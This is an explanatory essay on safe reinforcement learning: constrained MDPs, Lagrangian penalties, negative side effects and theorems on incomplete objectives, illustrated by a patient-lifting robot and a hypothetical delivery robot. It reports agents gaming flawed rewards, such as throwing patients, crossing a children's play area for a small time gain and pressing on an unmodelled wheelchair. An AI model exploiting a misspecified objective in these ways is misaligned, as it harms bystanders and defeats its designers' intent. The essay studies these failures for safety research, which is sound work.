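# Safety requirements in simulated training, and why agents respect only the constraints they are given

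## How an agent is trained in a simulator and given a safety requirement

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The program that controls the machine, called the agent, tries something and receives a numerical score for the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method for robots, driverless cars and software agents. They usually run it in a simulator, a program that imitates the world closely enough for the agent to practise in it. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) described this as the normal arrangement and noted that safety is of little concern there, since a simulated accident hurts nobody.

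Safety becomes a concern when the agent leaves the simulator and starts working around people. A safety requirement is a rule that the agent should never, or almost never, do a certain thing, such as hit a bystander, drop a patient or run a red light. Training can account for such a requirement only if someone has turned it into a quantity the simulator can compute.

### Trial and error

At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, which for a robot might include joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. It then chooses an action a according to a rule called the policy, π. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its internal weights. (These letters are standard and also appear in Bista's open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).) A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task. After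 every action the simulator returns a reward r, and J_r(π) is the total reward per rollout, averaged over many rollouts. The goal of training is to find the policy that maximizes J_r(π).

Nobody has to tell the agent how to do the task, so reinforcement learning suits problems in which judging a performance is easier than producing one. But an agent that starts out knowing nothing has to do many useless and dangerous things first. In the announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test tasks, the same three researchers give the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail and could hit anyone working nearby.

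Simulators are also useful because they are fast. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving policy on 20 billion simulated steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Each hour of training covered roughly 37,000 hours of driving. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, ran 2,048 copies of a simulated bed, wheelchair and patient in parallel, and took about an hour to train a humanoid robot's policy for lifting the patient between the bed and the wheelchair. Physical robots gather experience far more slowly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a policy on 16 physical robots and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience in four hours.

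Hardware also costs money and needs people to attend to it, and no real-world trial repeats exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulators differ from the world, gives all of these as reasons the field relies on simulation.

### Reward, cost and budget

Ray and colleagues see two problems with the obvious way to add safety, which is to reward the agent for finishing the task and subtract points for each collision. First, the designer has to guess the size of the penalty, because no calculation done before training can turn a limit on collisions into the right number. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to accept collisions as part of finishing the task. If it is too large, the agent may never learn the task, since standing still is the safest policy. Second, even a penalty that produces the right behaviour by the end of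 training doesn't limit accidents during training, which matters when the agent trains on real machines.

Their proposal was to standardise on an older piece of mathematics, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It keeps the reward for the task and adds one or more cost functions, c_1 to c_k, each of which counts one kind of unsafe event. In the simplest version a cost function returns 1 at any step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. J_ci(π) is the total of cost i that a policy runs up in a rollout, again averaged over many rollouts. For each cost a person chooses a budget d_i. The problem is then:

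maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i, for i = 1, …, k

In words: of all the policies that stay within every budget, find the one that does the task best.

The inequality is weaker than the word "constraint" may suggest because it limits only an average. A policy can meet it with many safe rollouts and a few terrible ones. It also permits some violations unless the budget is zero. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for rollouts of 1,000 steps, so an agent could spend 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe and still comply. A designer can be stricter by limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, the average cost over the worst few per cent of rollouts, or the expected cost in each state. These stricter forms still limit only what the cost functions count.

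### How training finds the price of a violation

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to let the training procedure set the penalty. The method attaches a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost, and looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The policy improves as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that its reward at each step is r − λc. Meanwhile, λ rises in proportion to J_c(π) − d when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

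OpenAI gives the example of a driverless car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

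In an invented example, each trip earns a reward of 10, and the car can drive in two ways. Reckless driving completes 12 trips a day with 3 collisions, and careful driving completes 8 trips a day with one collision every two days. The budget is 1 collision a day. With a fine of λ per collision, the daily reward is 120 − 3λ for reckless driving and 80 − 0.5λ for careful driving, so reckless driving scores higher until the fine reaches 16. If the fine starts at 5, training settles on reckless driving, and the fine rises because 3 collisions a day is over the budget. Once the fine passes 16, careful driving scores higher. Collisions then fall to 0.5 a day, which is under the budget, and the fine starts to fall.

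At a penalty of exactly 16, the two styles earn the same. A policy that drives recklessly one day in five and carefully on the other four averages 1 collision and 88 in fares a day, the most that any mixture of the two can earn within the budget. In general, CMDPs have a zero duality gap, meaning that the right penalty does as well as a hard limit would. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites this result as the guarantee that the method reaches the best permitted policy, given unlimited data.

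The example also shows that training treats a budget as an allowance. Where violations bring in reward, the best policy uses the allowance up.

The method works less neatly with limited data. The swing back and forth across a penalty of 16 is a small example of a problem researchers are still working on. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows a technique from control engineering to damp the oscillation. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an agent may break the constraint during learning if λ starts too low, and learn too slowly if it starts too high. These problems are inconveniences inside a simulator. It matters more to the people who later meet the machine that λ exists only during training. The finished policy acts from habits the penalties produced, without looking up a penalty or counting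 collisions first.

### The case for keeping "do" and "don't" apart

Ray and colleagues had reasons beyond convenience for separating the safety requirement from the task objective. One is that safety engineers already work with constraints when they identify hazards and keep the system away from them. Another is that once near misses fall to some level, reducing them further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, and a budget specifies that level while a weighted sum of objectives does not.

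They conjecture that safety requirements are easier to reuse across tasks than rewards are. A reward for assembling widgets contains very little information about how to assemble anything else, whereas a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building. If the conjecture holds, a laboratory could get such a cost function right once and reuse it for other tasks. They did not test this, and they leave to future work whether an agent stays within its constraints when only the task changes. In practice, though, the requirement's wording is easier to reuse than its code, which has to detect a strike in each new simulator.

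They also report the main criticism of their approach, which is that constraints merely move the problem from one function to another. People in AI safety worry about misspecified rewards, which look correct but lead to harmful behaviour. In a CMDP, somebody must still write the reward and must now write the cost functions too, and a mistake in those can also produce an unsafe agent.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints combine well with methods that learn from human data. If an algorithm can infer a reward function from people's judgements, it can infer a cost function the same way, and perhaps more easily, because a prohibition is a narrower thing to learn. That is a fair answer to the charge that constraints are useless, but it doesn't resolve the criticism itself, because the CMDP only defines how to use a list of costs and budgets after someone has made it. Ray and colleagues also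 argue that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, which seems right, but a harm that nobody thought of won't have a cost function.

### The forecast about simulated people

The 2019 paper also predicted that simulators would prove inadequate for problems centred on people or very complex systems, which would push training into the real world. Safe exploration, which means avoiding disasters while still learning, would then become urgent.

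Seven years later, the diagnosis looks correct. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with preset motions and basic reactions to the robot, because real behaviour is too dependent on context, and too often irrational, to model well. Coding agents present a similar problem. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by the coding-tool company Cursor in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that simulated coding environments remain the main way to train a coding agent and have worked very well. But the person giving the instructions is hard to simulate, so Cursor now also trains on its users' reactions, and can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. This is close to what the forecast described, and Cursor does it for the reason the forecast gave.

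Robots present a more mixed picture. Training on real hardware has certainly arrived: *Facet-0* (2026), a paper on precise assembly work, describes it as having "matured into post-training recipes for generalist policies", that is, ways to improve a robot policy that can already do many things. Wang and colleagues reached an average success rate of 95 per cent across eight tasks, among them restocking shelves and brewing tea. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their runs to improve a shared policy, which then succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of trials, depending on the task. (Strictly, the robots there imitate their own successful runs, which is a cousin of reinforcement learning.)

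These robots, however, handle objects. Their makers moved to real hardware because shops and workbenches vary more than any prepared dataset. The difficulty of simulating people played little part in the decision. They also did not adopt the safety mathematics that was supposed to accompany the move. Wang and colleagues' system gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. It has no cost function, and a human operator steps in when a run needs correcting.

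When a mistake could injure someone, agents still do most of their practice in simulation. Engineers at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, write in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) that letting a driving policy learn from its own actions on real roads is costly and impractical. Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles on public roads and billions in virtual worlds. It now generates rare scenes for its simulator, including a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. Miller and colleagues trained their lifting robot entirely in simulation, then tested it on a 15-kilogram mannequin.

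This kind of work also uses small amounts of real data. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person stand up. In tests on a manikin, the policy trained in the simulator did not reliably raise the robot's arms high enough. The researchers added five real demonstrations, totaling less than six and a half minutes, before the robot assisted one able-bodied volunteer.

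The forecast was right that people are the hardest thing to simulate, and roughly half right about the consequence. Training has moved into the real world where errors do little harm, but the machines most able to hurt someone still do most of their learning among simulated people or with no people at all.

### Two ways for a harm to escape training

A policy from a simulator can harm someone for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

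In the first case, nobody wrote the requirement down. The specification is the part of the safety requirements that a program can check, and anything else people expect of the agent is an unstated requirement. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for reaching a destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road if the reward does not rule these out. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, a comparison policy carried its simulated patient upside down by the ankles. The simulator represented all of this well, and anyone who watched the rollout could see what was wrong and write a cost function for it.

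In the second case, the simulator cannot produce the harm. Miller and colleagues fixed the simulated wheelchair in place, and some of their policies learned to push hard against it while lowering the patient into the seat. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. This is an unmodelled interaction, an effect between the agent and its surroundings that can happen in the world but not in the simulator.

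Writing down the requirement would not have helped here. Suppose the specification had included a cost of 1 for every step in which the wheelchair tips. The chair never tips in that simulator, so J_c(π) = 0 for every policy. The constraint always holds, λ falls to zero, and training returns the same policy as it would have without the constraint, with no violations recorded. Watching the rollouts would not have revealed much either, since the chair stays upright in all of them.

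The researchers solved the problem by enlarging the wheelchair's collision shape in the simulator, so the policy learned to keep clear of the real wheelchair. They could also have penalized force against the chair, which a physics simulator computes. Both fixes require someone to know, from outside the simulator, that wheelchairs can tip.

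## Why a trained agent ignores requirements it was not given

The robot that Miller and colleagues trained to lift a patient failed in both of these ways, and they describe each failure in enough detail to trace its cause. AIREC is a humanoid robot with 35 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement. In the simulator, it had to take a jointed human figure out of a bed and seat it in a wheelchair. The figure was 155 cm tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kg. In the harder version, called the far task, the wheelchair was further from the bed and there was an obstacle between them.

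### Throwing the patient

For comparison, Miller and colleagues trained a baseline with a conventional reward. The robot earned more as its hands came closer to the patient and as the patient's body came closer to its place in the chair. A run ended early if the robot tipped over or the patient fell below a set height. The reward for moving the patient did not depend on how the patient travelled.

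They trained the baseline on the far task five times, with different random seeds. One policy carried the patient upside down by the ankles. Two launched the patient overhead and behind the robot. One came closer to a proper transfer but flipped the patient through a full turn, and one succeeded. In the nearer task, too, baseline policies typically threw the patient, dropped the patient from one hand into the other, or lifted the patient by one thigh or the head.

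The reward measured how close the patient was to the wheelchair, and a patient flying towards it is getting closer, so none of this behaviour was a malfunction. The reward did not depend on how the patient was moved, so the method varied with the seed and happened to be acceptable in one of the five runs. If the reward had favoured cruelty, all five runs should have been cruel in much the same way.

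The remedy was to pay for transport only while the robot stayed close to the patient. The training program multiplies the transport reward by a gate, σ:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

The researchers paired points on the robot's hands and lower arms with points on the patient's shoulders and thighs, and d is the longest gap between any pair. The threshold d₀ is 0.3 m, and k sets how sharply the gate closes around it. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.05 m. If every gap is under 0.1 m, the robot receives at least 98 per cent of the transport reward. It receives half when the longest gap is 0.3 m, and about 0.25 per cent when the patient is in mid-air 0.6 m away. Because d is the longest gap, a good grip with one hand doesn't compensate for a forearm that is far from the patient.

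The gate does the same job as a cost function in a constrained Markov decision process by putting the requirement "keep hold of the person" into a number that training depends on. It differs from a cost function in that it has no budget and doesn't count violations. With the full method, policies from every seed carried the patient in the same style in both tasks, with small differences such as which part of the left leg the right hand went around.

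The gate may not account for all of that improvement, because the full method also differed from the baseline in other ways. The baseline policy observed the patient's position relative to only the robot's two hands, while the full method used eight points across the robot's body. The additional points give the policy a better chance of using the robot's forearms, whatever the reward. The full method also included a rough suggested path for the patient to follow.

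A simpler task gives cleaner evidence. The robot has to move a ball half a metre wide from a table into a raised box more than 2.5 m away, and Miller and colleagues added their changes one at a time. The baseline pushed the ball behind itself with its right hand. Given the extra observations, and a reward for bringing its whole upper body close to the ball, the robot put both arms around the ball, lifted it and threw it. When they added the gate, with a threshold of 0.5 m, the robot grasped and lifted the ball in nearly the same way but carried it to the box. It still could not get the ball in, because the shortest way to the goal ran into the box's side, until they added the suggested path over the top. One task with one kind of object can't show how often agents behave like this, but it does isolate the cause, since the robot could already hold the ball and held on to it throughout only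 when letting go reduced its reward.

Even the gated reward omits a lot. It measures distance, so a policy that crushed the patient's ribs would still keep the gate fully open. Miller and colleagues consider touch sensing over the robot's whole body essential for a patient's safety and comfort, but AIREC's policy had none.

They also ran into smaller versions of the same problem. At first the robot earned reward at every step for having the patient accurately placed, so it rushed to the chair to start earning sooner and placed the patient less precisely. They changed the reward to count only improvement. If u_t is the placement score at step t, the reward at that step became u_t − u_(t−1). Over a whole run these rewards add up to u_T − u_0, the final score minus the starting one, so arriving early earned nothing extra. Another term rewarded the robot for returning to its resting posture after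 the transfer. They had to switch this term off whenever the patient was out of place, because otherwise the robot could have earned the reward while shoving the patient aside.

### The chair that could not tip

The policies that leaned on the wheelchair had a different cause, the fixed chair in the simulator. The simulator did, however, enforce a limit on the robot's own balance. The physical AIREC has an emergency stop that triggers when its zero-moment point, roughly the spot on the floor where its weight and motion balance out, leaves a square 12 cm on a side. Miller and colleagues copied this rule into the simulator, where leaving the square ended the run and subtracted 1,000 points, and they gave the policy the balance measurements it needed to avoid doing so. Training therefore gave the policy a reason to keep the robot upright but no reason to keep the chair upright, though both requirements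 would have seemed obvious to a nurse.

Enlarging the chair's collision shape eliminated contact between the robot and the chair in the physical trials. But it did not teach the robot how hard a person can safely push on a wheelchair, which a caregiver would need to know to brace against one.

The physical trials are limited evidence that AIREC can lift a person. The team loosely tied the 15 kg mannequin's wrists and knees together to simplify the job. AIREC replayed movements from the simulator at a third of the original rate rather than running its policy, so it could not respond if the mannequin slipped. The same movements sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The robot's safety stops often triggered during the final lowering, a problem the team could not solve directly. Lifting a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC's motors are rated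 for 220.

Miller and colleagues state clearly that they demonstrated a physically possible motion and did not validate the system. The simulated failures are better evidence of why agents ignore requirements they were not given, because in simulation the researchers could see the reward each policy received for its behavior.

### Why a small gain outweighs any omitted harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the general argument before this robot existed, using an imagined robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect. It argues that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to all the others, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage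 for the task at hand".

Training ranks policies by J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), the total reward minus a penalty of λ for each unit of cost over the budget d. Let J_h(π) be the average amount of some harm h that a policy causes in a rollout. If h appears in neither the reward nor a cost, J_h has zero weight in the ranking. If two policies both stay within budget, the one that earns even a tiny amount more reward ranks higher, no matter how much more h it causes.

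Suppose a delivery robot in a large building can go around a children's play area in 100 seconds or through it in 98. The robot loses one point per second, and its designers, worried about breakages, have added a penalty of 1 for each piece of furniture it hits. It hits no furniture on either route, but it knocks into a child on one in 50 trips through the play area.

- Going around scores −100, with a cost of 0.
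- Going through scores −98, with a cost of 0.

The robot learns to go through. Its scores would be the same even if it hit a child on one crossing in five. The furniture constraint doesn't help, since both routes satisfy it and λ falls to zero. The designers' records would show a robot that is two seconds faster, with a perfect safety score.

If the designers set a limit of zero strikes on children, the penalty for a strike rises during training, as the driverless car's fine did. Once the penalty passes 100 points, the robot scores higher by going around the child. A limit of one strike per hundred deliveries would be appalling, but even that would halve the rate at which the robot struck children when it had no limit.

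*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on training language models, formalizes this argument by splitting the true reward into two parts, R_true = R_train + R_missing. A policy that is best for R_train is not the best for R_true if some other action would gain more missing reward than it gives up in training reward. If people would accept a delay of 10,000 seconds to avoid one collision with a child, going around gains 200 seconds per delivery in missing reward and gives up 2 seconds in training reward.

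A robot can ignore a requirement it was not given without wanting anything, knowing what a child is, or having learned its behaviour. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Its program covered floors and dirt in general but did not account for the owner's view of that particular dirt.

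### Why designers can't simply list everything

The designers should have thought of the children in this case. In general, though, Amodei and colleagues argued that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. A robot penalised for breaking a vase could still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. They suggested that designers really want something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a formula for those constraints.

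Later work has mostly agreed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes the difficulty to human preferences, which are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), ties it to the move from simulation to the real world. A designer can state the objective completely in an artificial setting such as Go, but Russell sees very little chance of doing so in the real world in a way that guarantees good results from more capable machines.

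Side effects also tend to be bad because, as Amodei and colleagues point out, people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. The designer could therefore penalise the agent for changing its surroundings at all, instead of listing harms. Avoiding damage to furniture is much the same problem for a painting robot as for a cleaning robot, so one good measure of impact might serve for many tasks.

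They then show how hard it is to define such a measure. If the penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing the room too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Results also depend on how the program describes the world, since it can treat a spinning fan as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time.

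Another option is to limit the agent's influence, measured by how many distinguishable outcomes its actions can bring about. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, since it can only press the button or leave it alone. The agent might even lower its measured influence by destroying a vase, because it would then no longer have the option of breaking it.

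*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated tests, includes one for this problem. It is a puzzle modelled on the game Sokoban, in which an agent can push a box into a position from which it can't be moved back. Methods that penalise impact had shown promise on such toy problems, but they were probably sensitive to which variables the designer chose to measure. The designer therefore still had to decide what matters, but had fewer things to list.

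### Variables at their extremes

An agent doesn't protect what its objective omits because it is indifferent to it. Russell (2014) had earlier made a stronger claim in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on Edge.org. He argued that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

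When variables compete for energy, space or time, the optimiser takes whatever an omitted variable is using and puts it towards improving the variables in its objective, until none is left to take. Russell was writing mainly about very capable systems, but FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also quoted his clarification that the problem would need solving even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate among people. The delivery robot is a very unintelligent example of such a system.

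The word "often" matters in his remark. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, notes that the claim is likely to hold when an agent pushes its own variables to unusual values, but that this is less clear when the agent only has to reach an ordinary target. A machine that must make as many widgets as possible could use every resource within reach, while one that must make 15 could apparently make them and stop.

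The post then finds a catch. Suppose the agent loses the square of its distance from the target. For a delivery robot that should arrive after exactly 100 seconds, with v as the actual time, the average score is

E[−(v − 100)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 100)²

The first term penalizes unpredictable arrival times, and the second is zero if the robot arrives on time on average. Suppose the route around the play area averages 100 seconds, but people in the corridor give it a standard deviation of 4 seconds, so it scores −16. If the robot instead waits two seconds and goes through the play area, it also averages 100 seconds, but with a standard deviation of 1 second, so it scores −1. Even if the designer dropped the demand for speed, the robot would still drive among the children, because its arrival time is more predictable on that route.

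### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which leaving an attribute out of a robot's objective becomes arbitrarily harmful. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes that people care about, and people's utility U(s) rises with each attribute. A state is possible only if it meets the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so each one uses up some of a common resource. Each attribute k has a minimum value, b_k. The robot receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

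Their first theorem proves a precise version of Russell's remark for this model. If the world settles into a final state as the robot optimises, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not yet have finished optimising.

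That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem concerns when it is one. Name any level of utility u, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will eventually bring people to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes, provided that:

- for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable
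- at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor
- the robot keeps going until its proxy score approaches the highest value possible

Compactness is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. Compactness holds, for example, when utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes, increasing any attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources, and each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it takes.

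Their example is a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and here we assume that none can go below zero. Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility is 16. The proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards them, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5, and someone checking then would see an improvement. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

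So an incomplete objective can do good for a while, and early results may be a poor guide to later ones. The loss in this example is modest because the floor is zero. The theorem's "arbitrarily bad" outcome is possible only if something can get far worse.

The delivery robot doesn't quite fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which assumes that every omitted attribute can be traded continuously for reward until it reaches its minimum. Children's safety and delivery time conflict at only one place in the building, where the robot can gain at most two seconds. If the play area were not a shortcut, the robot would leave the children alone. The assumption seems more plausible for a system with broad control over a shared resource than for a machine with one job. The effect has the same direction for the robot, but its size doesn't follow from the theorem.

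*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also reports Neth's objection to this kind of proxy, which is that a realistic proxy might be sensitive to everything people care about and wrong only in being too simple. The paper's own results suggest that such sensitivity is not much protection. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision between two trains. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 would pass any test that tolerates an error on one setting in four, and would then crash the trains. The paper's theorem shows that such a valuation exists, but not how likely training is to produce it.

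Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two positive results. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, then for a suitable proxy any gain in score is a gain in utility. This is the impact penalty again, and it has the same difficulty, since the robot must leave alone a large set of things nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people can step in. If the robot might be wasteful, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero.

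Engineers who watch simulated rollouts and then rewrite the reward, as Miller and colleagues did, are using an informal version of that second strategy. It can't address harms that never appear in the simulator, such as the wheelchair tipping over.

### Where the claim is too strong

Agents meet many requirements that nobody gave them, because doing so happens to help with the task. The claim that agents respect only the constraints they are given is therefore not literally true, though it is a good rule of thumb.

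In a further experiment with AIREC, Miller and colleagues applied random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the ball or to the patient's chest, with a 10 per cent chance at every step. They added no reward for a secure grip, but the policies still learned tighter grips, and the robot held the patient closer to its torso with its left hand wrapped over the shoulder. The existing reward already favoured holding on, because a patient knocked out of the robot's arms never reaches the chair.

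The same could happen to the delivery robot. If children in the play area delayed it by three seconds on average, the shortcut would take 101 seconds and the robot would go around, even without a rule about children. But they would be safe only because they slowed the robot down. If they learned to jump aside, the delay would disappear and the shortcut would be worth taking again, and no cost function would register the change. Such a coincidence also extends only as far as the task needs. AIREC's grip became as tight as the shoves required, but nothing in the reward made it comfortable.

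A policy that learns partly from recordings of people is another exception, because it may pick up some of their caution along with their skills without anyone specifying it.

The argument also assumes that training succeeds, since a weak agent may never find the harmful shortcut. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents judged purely by outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while one acting simply or at random does not. In their example, an untrained humanoid falls over and lies there. They add that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been benign and that designers could usually correct the objective. Under their conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces useful results.

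This is persuasive for harms that take skill to bring about, such as wrecking an electricity grid, but less so for machines that share a room with people. The flailing factory arm in OpenAI's example has no skill and can still break someone's jaw. For robots, more training removes some dangers and uncovers others. The throwing of the patient falls somewhere in between, because the robot needed considerable skill to launch a person over its head but still lacked the skill to seat them in a chair.

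Weak training may also lead an agent to break the requirements it was given. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, found violations of the written safety specification in 6 to 21 per cent of the runs that completed the task. Weaker policies looked safe only because they never engaged with the task.

Keeping to the written constraints is therefore different from having the right objective. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) found that researchers use "safe" for both, as well as for consistent performance and for accepting human intervention, and it includes all four in its own definition. Much of the technical work deals only with keeping to the constraints. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) observes that constrained training methods assume someone has specified the constraints correctly,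 and that an agent can satisfy all of them and still exploit a flawed reward. The delivery robot does this each time it crosses the play area without touching a chair.

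## Turning a safety requirement into something a program can check

Suppose the delivery robot's designers now want to protect people as well as furniture with the rule "do not hurt anyone". Before a simulator can use that rule, the designers have to make five decisions, and each one leaves something out.

They start by defining the harm as the robot driving into a person. This leaves out frightening a child, blocking a wheelchair user's way, and bumping into a shelf while someone is standing under it.

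The simulator can't compute pain, so the designers use a sign of harm that it can compute, the force of contact between the robot and a simulated body. Under this measure, someone who twists an ankle while jumping out of the robot's way counts as unhurt, because the robot never touched them.

They also need a threshold, because people often brush against trolleys without harm. Say they pick 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. The rule would apply that threshold to everyone, though a push that an adult barely notices can knock a toddler over. Working specifications contain many such thresholds. In *MANIGUARD*, the robot-arm benchmark, a jar counts as upright until it tilts more than 30 degrees, and a liquid counts as spilled once more than 15 per cent of it has left the container.

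The time frame also affects how much a harm counts. If the simulator counts harm only during one delivery, and the robot leaves a box in a dark corridor where someone trips over it an hour later, the fall doesn't count. Many training methods also discount, multiplying a cost by a factor below 1 for every step before it occurs. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) uses a factor of 0.99. If that factor applies to costs, an injury 500 steps into a rollout counts for less than 1 per cent of the same injury at the start.

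Finally, the designers choose how often they will tolerate the event. Even at one delivery in 10,000, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would strike someone about every 50 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would strike 20 people a day.

The finished rule is:

P(contact force exceeds 50 newtons at any moment of a delivery) ≤ 1/10,000

This is a sensible rule that a program can check, but a robot could satisfy it and still hurt people in any way the designers left out.

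### What an average lets through

A constrained Markov decision process is poor at specifying how often a violation is tolerated, because its budget applies only to the average across rollouts. Ray and colleagues used a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step rollout. An agent that takes no unsafe steps in 99 rollouts out of 100, but spends the whole of the other one in a danger zone, averages 10 unsafe steps per rollout and passes easily. It could do the same in 2 rollouts out of 100, averaging 20, and still pass.

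An agent that cuts the corner of the danger zone for 10 steps in every rollout also averages 10. Eckel and colleagues criticise the usual limit because it treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Other limits separate the two agents, but some rule out the agent that cuts the corner and others rule out the agent with the rare disaster.

| Limit | Cuts the corner for 10 steps in every rollout | Spends 1 whole rollout in 100 in the danger zone |
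|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 25 | Passes (10) | Passes (10) |
| Any violation in at most 2% of rollouts | Fails (100%) | Passes (1%) |
| Average over the worst 1% of rollouts at most 25 | Passes (10) | Fails (1,000) |
| Total cost never above 25 | Passes | Fails |
| Expected cost at most 0.025 in every state | Fails | Fails |
| No unsafe step, ever | Fails | Fails |

A chance constraint limits the share of rollouts with any violation. It suits collisions, where even one is too many, but it counts each violating rollout once, regardless of severity. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst rollouts, is sensitive to severity but allows routine small violations. A per-state limit applies separately in every situation the agent can reach, so 99 safe rollouts can't make up for a dangerous one.

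The last row is a worst-case constraint, which has to hold with probability 1. For a robot among people, no policy may satisfy it. A running child can collide with a robot that is standing still, so the robot can't guarantee "no contact, ever", and the designers would have to weaken the constraint to something like "no contact while moving".

The right form depends on the harm. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station. What matters there is the total energy used, so a limit on the sum is exactly right. A speed limit has to hold at every moment, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a form in which the limit can change along the way, as it does on a real road. They list seven forms in common use and work out which ones can stand in for which others. One of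 their substitutions relies on a simple inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

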